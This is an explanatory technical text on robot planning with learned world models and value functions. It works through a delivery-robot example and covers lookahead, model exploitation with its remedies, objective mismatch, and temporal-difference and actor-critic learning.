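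The planner in *V-JEPA 2* looks only one action ahead and has no critic. For picking and placing, people supplied a picture of the final goal and two of intermediate stages, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. The controller pursued the three pictures in order, for 4, 10 and 4 steps. The intermediate pictures serve as a terminal value, since each shows a good position to reach before the task is finished. Without them the planner would have to look much further ahead, which *V-JEPA 2* describes as hard because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

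The choice of world model also limits the search. The same laboratory tests included Cosmos, a model that generates video. With only 80 samples per round, it took 4 minutes per action, or more than an hour to try to pick up and place one object, and it never succeeded.

### Gradient-based planning

When the world model and the value function are differentiable, as in LeCun's design, the planner can improve all the actions at once:

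new plan = old plan + step size × gradient of J

Repeatedly adjusting the actions using the gradient gradually improves the plan. A single gradient shows which way to adjust every action in a long sequence, whereas random sampling becomes less efficient as the plan gets longer. The method suits smooth problems with many continuous quantities, such as the joint movements of an arm.

Gradient search makes local improvements, so a plan that passes to the left of a pillar will rarely end up on the right, even if that side is shorter. Planners therefore usually start from many different plans. In one comparison, Sommer and Schilling improved 300 plans in parallel for 10 steps each and used the best one. Gradients handle either-or choices badly, and Bertsekas notes that planners may need mixed-integer programming, a slower class of methods, for these.

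### Storing the results of search

A controller that repeatedly faces similar situations can do its searching beforehand. Engineers run a slow planner in many states, record the action it chooses in each, and train a network to produce the same action directly. For the delivery robot, the stored result is to deliver at High and recharge at Low.

A stored policy works well when decisions must be fast and the objective seldom changes. It can also supply promising starting points for a search. AlphaZero's training produces a stored policy that can pick a chess move instantly, but Bertsekas reports that the program plays much better when it also searches from the current position. The search corrects many of the errors in the stored policy and in the network that scores positions.

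*Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Meta that can plan in a fast or a slow mode. The model watches a video and writes a plan in ordinary language, such as a recipe, describing how each step changes the situation. It writes a single plan in fast mode and 20 in slow mode, where a separate critic picks the one whose described results best fit the goal.

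Five people compared 550 pairs of plans from several systems, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The slow mode scored 1,261. Chen and colleagues list the fast mode at 992 in their results table, which would mean that people prefer the slow mode's plans about 82% of the time. But elsewhere they describe the 992 system as one whose critic deliberately picks the *highest-cost* plan. If so, the gap is between the critic's lowest-cost and highest-cost plans, and is little evidence of how much search improves on a single plan. The judges also only read the plans, which nobody carried out.

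### What an inaccurate value function costs

Suppose the estimate V̂ is wrong by at most ε in any state, and the controller looks one step ahead with a correct world model. Singh and Yee proved a limit on the loss, which Sikchi and colleagues restate:

loss ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)

The loss is the difference in total discounted reward between the best policy and the one the controller follows, and it is at most 2γε/(1 − γ). The 2 is there because the controller may rate one next state too high by ε and another too low by ε. The γ is there because those states lie one step away. Dividing by 1 − γ allows for the same mistake at every step forever. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the limit is 18ε.

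This is a worst case, and the robot usually does better. Errors below about 1.3 points can't push the estimated gap between High and Low under 3.17, so the robot loses nothing. A slightly larger error can make it deliver at Low every time. Starting from Low, it then loses 13 points, less than the 23.5 the formula allows. The loss jumps from 0 to 13 because an error matters only if it changes what the robot chooses.

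Looking further ahead tightens the limit. Bertsekas points out that planning H steps ahead is the same as planning one step ahead with a better value function, namely the one that H − 1 rounds of Bellman's successive approximation would produce. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ. For a controller that replans after every action, the limit becomes

loss ≤ 2γᴴε / (1 − γ)

At ten steps that is about 7ε instead of 18ε. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives the same factor of γᴴ for systems that keep improving their policy from inaccurate estimates.

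Both formulas assume a perfect world model. Sikchi and colleagues add a term for the model's errors, which grows with the length of the plan. Their proof assumes that the controller carries out all H actions before replanning, so it doesn't exactly describe model predictive control. Still, they reasonably advise looking further ahead when the value function's errors are larger than the world model's, and *Look Before Leap* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

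### Lookahead as a Newton step

Bertsekas has a more optimistic account of why lookahead works. He shows that one-step lookahead applies a step of Newton's method to the Bellman equation. Newton's method solves a difficult equation by replacing it with a straight-line approximation at the current guess and using the solution of that easier equation as the next guess.

The Bellman equation is hard to solve because it takes a maximum over several options, which makes it nonlinear. A controller with an estimate V̂ picks the option with the highest value under that estimate. Fixing those choices makes the equations linear, and their solution is the true value of the policy the controller follows. The controller's actual performance is therefore the result of one step of Newton's method starting from V̂.

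The delivery robot needs two such steps. Starting from values of zero, one-step lookahead selects delivery in both states, and the true values of that policy are 36.2 at High and 29.1 at Low. When these values become the new estimate, the gap between them is 7.1, so the robot recharges at Low and reaches the best possible values, 47.9 at High and 42.1 at Low. Successive approximation took about sixty rounds to get within 0.1 of these values.

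This second step is an example of *rollout*, in which a planner estimates the terminal value by simulating a simple fixed policy from the end of each plan. Here that policy was to deliver every time. TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program, used rollout to make up for a short search, because dice rolls make the game tree grow too quickly to explore deeply.

Newton's method roughly squares the error at each iteration when it is close to the right answer, so a small error becomes tiny. Bertsekas's standard example involves a single number, such as a robot's distance x from the centre of a corridor. Suppose the robot can shift sideways by u at each step, the cost of a step is x² + u², and there is no discounting. The total cost under the best policy is then 1.618x².

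If the terminal cost is x², which is 38% too low, one-step planning moves the robot halfway back to the centre each time. The total cost is then 1.667x², only 3% above the best. With no terminal cost, the robot never moves, because moving adds to the cost now and reduces it only after the horizon. It therefore incurs a cost of x² at every step forever. If it plans two steps ahead, still with no terminal cost, it again moves halfway to the centre each time.

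Bertsekas concludes that the search a controller does while acting matters more than its earlier training. He adds that with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, long enough lookahead gives the best policy regardless of the terminal value. The delivery robot is consistent with this result, since it chooses correctly whenever it looks ahead four or more steps.

His chess and backgammon examples are strong evidence, but those programs simulate moves with the exact rules of the game. A robot with a learned world model may not benefit as much from a longer search.

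### Why the winning plan disappoints

Every score contains some error, and choosing the highest score favours plans whose errors happen to be positive. Suppose a planner compares equally good plans, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the chosen plan's score is too high by 1.5 with 10 plans, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. Decision analysts call this effect the *optimizer's curse*.

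If the plans really are equally good, the controller's forecast is wrong but its choice is no worse. The effect does harm when some scores are less reliable than others. For example, a controller might correctly score a familiar route worth 42, while its scores for 100 unfamiliar routes worth 40 each have a standard error of 1. About 90% of the time, at least one unfamiliar route will score above 42, and the controller will choose an unfamiliar route and lose 2 points. With 10 unfamiliar routes, this happens about 21% of the time. Considering more plans can therefore make the decision worse, even though the highest score keeps rising.

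Errors that all plans share don't affect the choice, because they cancel when the plans are compared. Related plans often have related errors, so the effect in a real planner may be smaller than these figures.

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in AntMaze, a simulation of a four-legged robot navigating a maze. They tested H-JEPA, a gradient-based planner, and saved the exact simulator state at 720 points to compare the predicted result of a plan with what happened when the robot carried it out. They measured the error of each result as its squared distance from a subgoal in the model's representation.

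During the first 10 gradient steps, the actual error fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 30 steps it was 22.8, and after 90 it had risen to 23.4. The predicted error kept falling throughout, and the gap between the predicted and actual error nearly doubled, to 16.7.

They then used the same world model to rank eight plans at each of 300 states. When the plans came from long gradient searches, the model picked the best one 12.0% of the time, about the same as guessing (12.5%). When they came from a network that had learned to propose plans from recorded behaviour, it picked the best one 22.0% of the time. Some of that difference may arise because eight long searches produce similar results, which leaves little to distinguish them. But the long searches also produced far more overoptimism, with an average gap of 17.4 compared with 1.2. Plans that exploit errors in the world model are a serious problem,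 and engineers have several ways to catch them.

### Planners that search less

Liu and colleagues used these findings to design CriticJEPA, which they released in November 2026. A network learns from recordings which actions led where, then proposes a pool of plans suited to the current state and goal. The planner improves each plan with five small gradient steps, with a penalty for moving far from the original proposal. The world model, which stays unchanged, then simulates the finished plans, and the planner picks the best. The same process sets subgoals at longer time scales and movements at the shortest.

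In AntMaze this raised success from 67.6% to 89.1% with 26 times less computation than H-JEPA. Part of the gain comes from the proposals, which draw on the recordings, while H-JEPA starts from random plans. But the proposals aren't enough by themselves. Carrying out a single proposal without comparing alternatives succeeded only 44.7% of the time. Choosing from a pool of proposals, without any gradient steps, raised that to 78.7%.

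The best amount of search varied with the task. In a cube-moving task, the first proposal always worked, so comparing alternatives could not improve the result. In the hardest version of a block-pushing task, CriticJEPA's success rate was low at 22.7%, but more than double H-JEPA's 9.3%.

Sommer and Schilling's planner RP1, from August 2026, learns how to improve a plan. It starts with a plan of zeros, simulates it, and gets the critic's estimate of the remaining steps and the gradient for every action. A small network uses both to revise the plan. RP1 repeats this eight times, which takes nine simulations in all. The cross-entropy method that Sommer and Schilling compared it with used 9,000, from 30 rounds of 300 samples.

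In a task where a robot arm had to move a cube to a goal 25 actions away, RP1 succeeded 92.7% of the time and the cross-entropy method with a critic 80.0%. Both figures are inflated because 56% of the tests would have counted as successes even if the robot had done nothing. In the remaining tests, RP1 succeeded 83.4% of the time and the cross-entropy method 54.5%.

RP1 was 13 times faster than the cross-entropy method with one controller running on the graphics processor, and 67 times faster with 50 controllers sharing it. Both speedups are smaller than the thousandfold reduction in simulations because the processor can run many simulations at once.

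RP1 moves some of the work of planning into training, and engineers have to retrain it for each new world model and each goal distance. It was trained on recorded data, but the researchers chose which trained version to keep by running 43,200 simulated episodes for each combination of task, world model and goal distance. Running that many episodes on a physical robot would be impractical. The researchers didn't compare RP1 with a stored policy trained on the same critic, so it isn't clear how much the nine remaining simulations contribute.

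## Learning the world model and catching plans that exploit it

So far, the delivery robot has planned with the true probability of getting stranded at Low, 0.3. A real robot has to estimate that number from experience, and a bad estimate can produce bad plans even when the search and the rewards are correct.

### Counting outcomes

The simplest way to learn a world model is to count what happens. Suppose the robot starts with a *uniform prior*, meaning that it treats every stranding probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n deliveries at Low and k strandings, its estimate is

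p̂ = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary stranding and one imaginary success to the record. These imaginary trips stop the robot from concluding after two good trips that stranding is impossible, and they matter less as real trips accumulate.

The robot only needs to estimate the probability of stranding, p, well enough to tell whether it is above a threshold. If the robot acts well afterwards, delivering at Low is worth 47.9 − 24.8p and recharging is worth 42.1, so it should recharge only if p is above 0.234.

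Now suppose the robot gets stranded once in its first ten deliveries at Low. Its estimate is 2/12, or 0.17, so it delivers when it should recharge. Ten deliveries bring one stranding or none about 15% of the time. The robot loses about 1.6 points each time it makes this mistake, but it also gets more data. As it keeps delivering, its estimate moves towards 0.3 and it eventually starts to recharge.

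### Exploration

Bad luck at the start is harder to correct. If the robot gets stranded twice in its first three deliveries, its estimate is 3/5, or 0.6, and from then on it always recharges at Low. It makes no more deliveries there, so the estimate stays at 0.6.

With a true probability of 0.3, recharging happens to be the right choice anyway. But if the robot had a better battery and the true probability were 0.1, the best policy would be to deliver every time, which is worth 72.5 at Low instead of 42.1, and the robot would never find out. The robot tends to correct an estimate that is too optimistic by acting on it, but one that is too pessimistic can last forever because the robot avoids the action that would test it.

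This robot would never make a first delivery at Low on its own, because its estimate before any trials is 0.5. Either someone has to order the early trips, or the robot has to *explore*, which means trying an action partly for the information it brings.

One common method is to choose a random action some small fraction of the time. Another is to draw a probability of stranding from the robot's current belief and act as if it were true. After two strandings in three trips, the draw would fall below 0.234 on about one in 24 visits to Low, and the robot would then deliver. Eight successes in a row would bring its estimate down to 0.231 and change its usual choice. A third method adds a small bonus to the objective for keeping the choice of actions varied. Dreamer, a system that learns to play video games and control simulated robots, uses this bonus (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025,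 *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*).

Exploration is harder when mistakes are dangerous. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) point out in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* that a machine needs data from unsafe states to model hazards accurately, but can avoid every unsafe state only if it already knows where the hazards are. Engineers usually compromise by limiting the expected total of safety violations and letting the machine explore within that limit. They can also collect the dangerous data in a simulator, if the simulator models the hazards accurately.

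### Fitting a model by prediction error

A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so it can't count outcomes for each state. Engineers instead train a neural network f that takes a state z and an action a and predicts the next state. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of

‖f(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

over recorded steps, where the double bars mean the distance between the prediction and what actually followed. If the network outputs probabilities, training makes the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. Either way the network can generalise, so a skid on one wet floor can change its predictions for another.

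How well the learned model generalises depends on the recordings it was trained on. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, contrast two ways of collecting them. Control engineers traditionally choose test inputs that cover the whole range of states. A machine that learns while pursuing a task collects most of its data along its usual routes to the goal, so its model can be badly wrong a short distance from them.

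### Predicting in a compressed representation

Predicting every pixel of the next image wastes computation on reflections and flickering lights. Most newer systems therefore use an *encoder*, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers. They then predict the next list instead of the next image.

Training must make the encoder keep useful information. If training rewarded only predictability, the encoder could output the same list for every image. The next list would then be perfectly predictable but contain no information about the world. Researchers call this *collapse*.

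Dreamer prevents collapse mainly by reconstructing the image from the compressed representation, which is impossible if the representation is empty. It also predicts the reward and whether the task continues. Two other terms in its training loss measure the difference between the representation predicted in advance and the one the encoder produces when the image arrives. One term improves the predictor, and the other, with a tenth of the weight, makes the encoder's output easier to predict. Training ignores both terms once the difference is below about 1.44 bits, so that the encoder doesn't discard information just to make its output slightly more predictable.

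Dreamer then trains a policy and a critic on imagined sequences of up to 16 steps. When it acts, it uses the stored policy without searching. It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and it was the first system to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a curriculum.

*Joint-embedding* models, such as V-JEPA 2, skip the reconstruction and predict only the representation of the next observation. *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* explains that this avoids modelling unpredictable noise. Without reconstruction, these models need another way to prevent collapse. *LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced LeWM, which is trained to spread its representations out in a bell-shaped distribution. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) instead requires that the action taken between two successive observations can be identified from their representations.

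This raised planning success from 58% to 80% on a simulated scene with many objects to manipulate. It did less well on the PushT task, where an arm pushes a block. The block moves only when the arm touches it, so a network can usually identify the arm's action without representing the block.

### Accurate models that choose badly

The robot's two unlucky records give estimates of 0.17 and 0.6, when the true value is 0.3. The estimate of 0.17 is closer and predicts future trips better by the usual statistical measure, but it leads the robot to deliver at Low, which is the wrong choice. With the estimate of 0.6, the robot correctly recharges.

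Lambert and colleagues named this problem *objective mismatch*. Training minimises prediction error, but the designers care about the controller's reward, and improving one doesn't guarantee improving the other. The researchers took a model that a planner used to balance a pole on a moving cart and altered its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the planner's reward without worsening the model's predictions. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while accuracy on recorded data improved slightly. This deliberate attack shows that such a failure is possible, not how often it happens. But across 1,000 ordinary models of the same task, accuracy over the full range of states also showed no clear relation to reward.

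The problem persists in newer models. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models for a simulated cube-moving task. Prediction accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.50 with planning success. The correlation was 0.81 for how well a small network could identify the action from a real change in the model's representation. This makes sense because a planner can't choose between two actions if the model represents their effects the same way. The test takes seconds, but most of the evidence for it comes from variants of one model. It ranked models from different families less reliably until the researchers adjusted it.

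Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that objective mismatch has recurred in research on video-generating world models. In many papers, researchers measure how realistic the videos look and then suggest that the model is useful for control. A realistic video of a robot arm may still show the wrong result for the action the arm took.

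One remedy is to give more weight in training to the situations that matter. Lambert and colleagues weighted each recorded step by its closeness to an expert's path, and the cart's controller needed less training data. But this method requires knowing a good path beforehand, which the planner is usually supposed to find.

### Predicting only what affects value

A more thorough answer is to stop asking the model for anything that doesn't affect the planner's calculations. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and value functions if both models give the same result for

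expected reward + γ × expected value of the next state

in every state, for every policy and value function in the set. This is the quantity on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.

For the delivery robot, delivering at Low has an average reward of 1, and the average value of the next state is 0.7 × 42.1 + 0.3 × 47.9 = 43.8. A model could predict that delivering always brings a reward of 1 and leads to a third battery level with a value of 43.8. No delivery brings a reward of 1, and the third level doesn't exist. But the score is still 40.5, so the robot makes the right choice.

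MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns its model in a similar way. As *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes, MuZero encodes a real situation and runs its model forward for several steps along the actions actually taken. At each step it predicts the reward, the value, and the actions its search preferred, and training compares these predictions with the record. It never has to predict the next image or board position. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that when a simplified version of this training loss is small, the model's departure from value equivalence is also small.

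MuZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go, but its model is accurate only for a fairly narrow range of policies. Jinke He and colleagues trained 80 MuZero systems on three simple games and tested how well each model predicted the rewards that other policies would collect. The errors grew as those policies differed more from the behaviour MuZero had learned from. Planning with the model still worked better than using the learned policy alone, partly because the search favours actions the policy already rates highly, where the model is more reliable.

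The main drawback appears when the objective changes. Suppose the building manager reduces the penalty for stranding from 20 to 5. The average reward for delivering at Low rises from 1 to 5.5, and the robot should now deliver every time. A model that stored the probability of stranding could be used to calculate this. The value-equivalent model stored only the average of 1, which isn't enough to recover the 0.3 probability of stranding. Grimm and colleagues also proved that as the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models qualify, until only the true model is left, so a designer who expects many different objectives needs something close to the full model.

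In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) tested this kind of change by training systems to reach a goal in one room of a simulated building, or to push boxes to certain places, and then moving the goals. Dreamer's representation depends only partly on rewards, because it is also trained to reconstruct images. Dreamer still failed to adapt in four of the five tasks, even after the researchers relabelled its old recordings with the new rewards. In two of those four, however, it had never reliably learned the original task, so its failure there is weak evidence about transfer.

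Their own model predicts named properties, such as the robot's position, and calculates the reward from these by a rule that people can replace. When trained with labels for those properties, it adapted to all five new goals without further trials in the environment. But someone has to supply the labels and choose the properties beforehand, and a later objective can't use any property they left out.

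### How often planners exploit a model

*Model exploitation* is the selection of a plan that scores well only because the model is wrong about it. It is a harmful result of picking the highest of many uncertain scores. It can happen even when the model is accurate on average, because a system that optimises against a model may steer towards the few states where the model is wrong, as Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) note in *Mismatched No More*.

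Researchers had seen plans exploit the world model mainly in gradient-based planners, and thought the cross-entropy method (CEM) was fairly safe. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between a plan's predicted and actual distance from the goal in a simple maze. The difference grew steadily with gradient search and was close to zero with CEM.

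In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (November 2026), Tian, Wen and Li tested more combinations and found that CEM is often unsafe too. The title refers to images optimised until a classifier labels them as cats with high confidence, although a person sees only coloured blocks. The authors call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails to when carried out, and *genuine* if it reaches the goal when carried out.

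Most studies report only whether the robot succeeds in the end. Tian and colleagues ran CEM's plan in a simulator after each of its 30 search rounds, always from the same starting point. On Wall, a task where a point must pass through a door between two rooms, they used the released DINO-WM model. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, fell to 39% after 30, and was 28% when they extended the search to 60, even though the predicted cost fell throughout.

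They define a planner's *adversarial rate* as

problems solved in some round but failed by the final plan ÷ problems solved in some round

On Wall, CEM solved 122 of 148 problems in at least one round, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122 (52%). Across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, this failure rate was 14% to 68% in seven and 8% or less in the other six. The seven include all three released models tested, and both CEM and the related method MPPI. DINO-WM with CEM had a rate of zero on a maze task, which agrees with what Agrawal and colleagues saw.

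The rate probably overstates exploitation somewhat, because a planner whose plans fluctuate gets 30 chances to solve a problem by luck but only one chance to keep the solution. But luck can't explain the fall from 56% to 39% on Wall, and whenever the researchers could compare the two plans for a problem, the model predicted a lower cost for the failing one.

The worst case also had an ordinary cause, an inconsistency in the released Wall data. For every unit of action, the point moves two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned a mixture of the two and underestimated how far an action moves the point, and CEM found plans that exploited the error. The model's prediction error on held-out data looked normal.

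Tian and colleagues then tried to recognise an adversarial plan from its prediction. They tested the predicted cost, the distance from the training data, and several other measures of unfamiliarity. None scored above 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The planner had already adjusted its actions until the predicted future looked like a success, so good and bad plans had equally convincing predictions.

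### The round-trip check

A plan also contains actions, and these should agree with the predicted states. The *round-trip check* uses a small *inverse-dynamics* network, which looks at two successive states and estimates the action between them:

1. The world model predicts the states that a candidate plan will produce.
2. The small network estimates the actions from those predicted states.
3. The planner compares these estimates with the actions in the plan and adds a penalty for any mismatch.

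For example, a plan's movements to the right might add up to 10, while the predicted states look like the result of movements that add up to 6. The squared mismatch is 16. The planner can now choose a plan with a slightly higher predicted cost and no mismatch instead.

The sum matters because these models predict one state for every five actions. Moving 1, 3, 0, 2 and 4 units ends in the same place as moving 2 units five times, so the states before and after don't determine the individual actions. On TwoRoom, a network trained to estimate the sum explained 96% of its variation, while one trained to estimate the five actions separately did no better than guessing their average. ACID, an earlier method, compares individual actions, and that version reached 64% success on Wall at its published weight.

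The full penalised cost is

c̃ = ĉ + β × (σ(ĉ) / σ(r)) × r

Here ĉ is the predicted cost, and r is the squared mismatch averaged over the plan. Each σ is the standard deviation among the candidates in that round, so the ratio puts the penalty on the same scale as the cost. The only setting to choose is β, which Tian and colleagues picked using about 50 separate problems for each task. Training the network takes 5 to 15 minutes and leaves the world model unchanged.

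| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
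| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check raised success in all seven cases with high adversarial rates, and five of those gains were statistically significant. Where the rate was low, the check brought no significant gain and success usually fell. Engineers should therefore measure the adversarial rate before adding the check, which requires a simulator or a place where a robot can safely carry out bad plans. Reacher, an arm driven by torques at its joints, improved only a little, probably because its movements don't depend simply on the sum of its actions.

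These figures come from carrying out one plan to the end. Replanning reduces the harm from plans that exploit the model. On Wall, the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, before CEM's plans get worse, and allows a second plan. CEM then succeeded 88% of the time without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, where an arm moves a cube, the check raised success from 70% to 81% even with replanning.

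Agreement between actions and predictions doesn't prove that the predictions are right. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found models whose predicted changes revealed the action very clearly, but the code for reading it didn't work on real changes. Tian and colleagues reduce this danger by training their small network on real recordings. But if a model fails to represent a wall, a plan to drive through it at normal speed could still pass the check, because every predicted movement would match its action.

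### What the other remedies cost

Tian and colleagues also tried several alternatives on Wall, with CEM and no replanning:

| Remedy | Success | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | |
| Limit actions to the range in the training data | 52% | Excludes some useful actions |
| Stop the search early | 56% | Separate trials to find the stopping point |
| Penalise disagreement among five models | 61% | Four more models to train, and five to run |
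| Round-trip check | 76% | One small network and 0.2% more planning time |
| Retrain on corrected labels | 82% | Somebody has to discover the fault |

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained separately for the same task. Their predictions tend to be similar where they had plenty of training data and to differ elsewhere, so a planner can subtract a penalty from each plan's score based on how much the predictions differ. The method fails when all the models share an error, which may well happen if they were trained on the same faulty labels.

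The delivery robot can apply an uncertainty penalty without an ensemble. After one stranding in ten trips, it estimates the probability of stranding at 0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If it adds one standard deviation, it plans with 0.27 and correctly recharges. But it then makes no more deliveries at Low, so it gets no new data that could shrink the penalty. An uncertainty penalty is the opposite of an exploration bonus, so designers usually have to decide when the machine should learn and when it should be careful.

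Keeping plans near the training data takes less computation. The crudest way is the limit on actions in the table, which lowered success on Cube from 64% to 61% because a planner can combine ordinary actions into a sequence the model mispredicts. MuZero's preference for familiar actions is a softer restriction. Latyshev and colleagues designed a system that falls back on a cautious stored policy unless its critics rate the planned action at least as high for reward and no worse for safety. All of these methods miss some good plans that nobody has tried, and the fallback depends on the critics being accurate.

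Engineers can also retrain the model. Agrawal and colleagues took recorded steps, altered each state and action slightly in the direction that most increased the prediction error, and trained the model to still predict the original result. This smoothed the model's response to small changes, which left fewer false solutions for a gradient-based planner to find. The planner's success rate rose from 76% to 92% on PushT, 80% to 96% on Wall, and 68% to 98% in the maze. It matched or beat CEM in about a tenth of the time. The method needs no simulator, but it adds a training stage, and alterations that are too large make planning worse, perhaps because the model stops distinguishing between actions that differ.

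They also tried the more obvious approach of running the planner's own plans in a simulator and training on the results. This raised success in the maze to 88% but made no difference on PushT or Wall. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone won't fix gradient-based planning. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) instead changes the comparison used in training, so that the model learns from the results of the recorded action alongside those of alternative actions. This improved planning with both LeWM and a second joint-embedding model.

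## Learning the value function from experience

A robot can learn values directly from what happens to it, without first estimating the probability of getting stranded. Most critics learn this way, and the learning rule causes several of their typical errors.

### Temporal-difference learning

After each step, the robot compares its estimate for the state it left with what it has just found out. The difference is the *temporal-difference error*:

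δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

The symbols are those of the Bellman equation, except that V is now only the robot's current estimate. A positive error means that the step went better than estimated. The robot then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new evidence:

new V(s) = V(s) + α δ

The *step size* α is between 0 and 1. Suppose the delivery robot starts with both values at zero, uses a step size of 0.5, and delivers, recharges and delivers again:

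| Step | Reward plus discounted next value | Old value | Error | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at High | 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 | 0 | 10 | High: 5 |
| Recharge at Low | −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | Low: 1.75 |
| Deliver at High | 10 + 0.9 × 1.75 = 11.58 | 5 | 6.58 | High: 8.29 |

The robot lost a point by recharging, but the value of Low still rose because recharging led to High, which already had a value of 5. If the robot had recharged before ever making a delivery, the same step would have lowered the value of Low to −0.5. If it keeps alternating between deliveries and recharging, both values come within 0.1 of the correct ones, 47.9 for High and 42.1 for Low, after about 180 steps.

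To choose between actions without a world model, the robot can store a separate value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. *Q-learning* does this, and its error uses the best action available in the next state:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

At Low, recharging is worth only 1.6 more than delivering, but the estimate from a single delivery is 47.9 if it succeeds and 23.1 if the robot is stranded. With a step size of 0.5, the learned value of delivering would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 6.6, even if every other value were already right. A step size of 0.01 reduces this to 0.8, but the robot then needs hundreds of deliveries to correct a large error. Engineers often start with a large step size and reduce it as the robot learns.

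### Learning from complete returns

The robot could instead wait, add up the discounted rewards it actually collects after leaving a state, and move its estimate of that state's value towards this total, called the *return*. The calculation doesn't use the estimated value of High, so an error there can't distort the value of Low.

Returns are noisy because each one includes the chance outcomes of every later step. For a robot that always delivers, returns from Low have a standard deviation of about 22, compared with about 11 for the temporal-difference target once the values are right. Learning from returns therefore takes about four times as many trials to reach the same precision. The robot also has to wait to learn from a return until the task ends, or until discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible.

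Using one's own estimates as part of the target is called *bootstrapping*. Many systems bootstrap only partly, by combining the errors from a run of steps:

A = δ₀ + γλ δ₁ + (γλ)² δ₂ + …

The result, A, estimates the *advantage*, or how much better an action was than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. If λ is 0, A includes only the first error. If λ is 1, the intermediate estimates cancel out, so A is the complete return minus V(s). Values in between balance the bias of an inaccurate critic against the noise of a complete return.

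### How actor and critic train each other

In *actor-critic* training, the actor is a stored policy that gives each action a probability. After each error, the critic corrects its estimate, and the actor makes the action taken more likely if the error was positive and less likely if it was negative.

Suppose the critic's values are correct and the robot tries delivering at Low. If it succeeds, the error is 47.9 − 42.1 = 5.8. If it gets stranded, the error is 23.1 − 42.1 = −19. The actor therefore raises the probability of delivering after the seven trips in ten that succeed, but lowers it by much more after each of the three that fail. The average error is −1.6, which is how much worse delivering is than recharging, so over many trips the actor delivers at Low less often.

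This works even if the critic has no information about the best policy. While the robot always delivers, the correct values for its behaviour are 36.2 at High and 29.1 at Low. If it then happens to recharge at Low, the error is −1 + 0.9 × 36.2 − 29.1 = 2.5, so the actor recharges more often. That raises the true value of both states, so the critic's estimates become too low and it has to raise them.

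If the actor changes quickly, the critic can end up estimating values for a policy the robot no longer follows. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) identify this interdependence between actor and critic as the main source of instability when a language model learns from one attempt per task. They update the critic twice for every actor update.

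### Albus's learning rules

In his 1991 architecture, Albus had value judgment control learning in all the other modules. He treats each module as a network of weighted connections and changes a weight by

Δw = g × a × p

where a is the activity of the connection's input, p is the activity of its output, and g is the *learning gain*. Value judgment computes the gain. Good results make it positive, which strengthens the connections that were active, and bad results make it negative, which weakens them. In learning a task, the gain depends on the difference between the actual and the desired result.

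For facts about the world, such as how much charge is left in a battery, the gain is

g = Kₛ × (1 − Kₘ) × importance

Kₛ is the confidence in the observation, and Kₘ is the confidence in the world model's prediction. If the importance is 1 and Kₛ is 0.9, the gain is 0.81 when Kₘ is 0.1, but only 0.09 when Kₘ is 0.9. The machine therefore learns most from reliable observations of important things it was unsure about.

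Albus warned that learning from reward is positive feedback. When a task is rewarded, the machine does it more often, which brings more reward and makes the task more likely still. This can drive the selection of goals into saturation, "producing effects like addiction", unless something like fatigue, boredom or satiety supplies enough negative gain. For example, if a connection's input is 1, its output equals its weight and the gain is 0.1, then each reward multiplies the weight by 1.1, and fifty rewards make it about 117 times as large.

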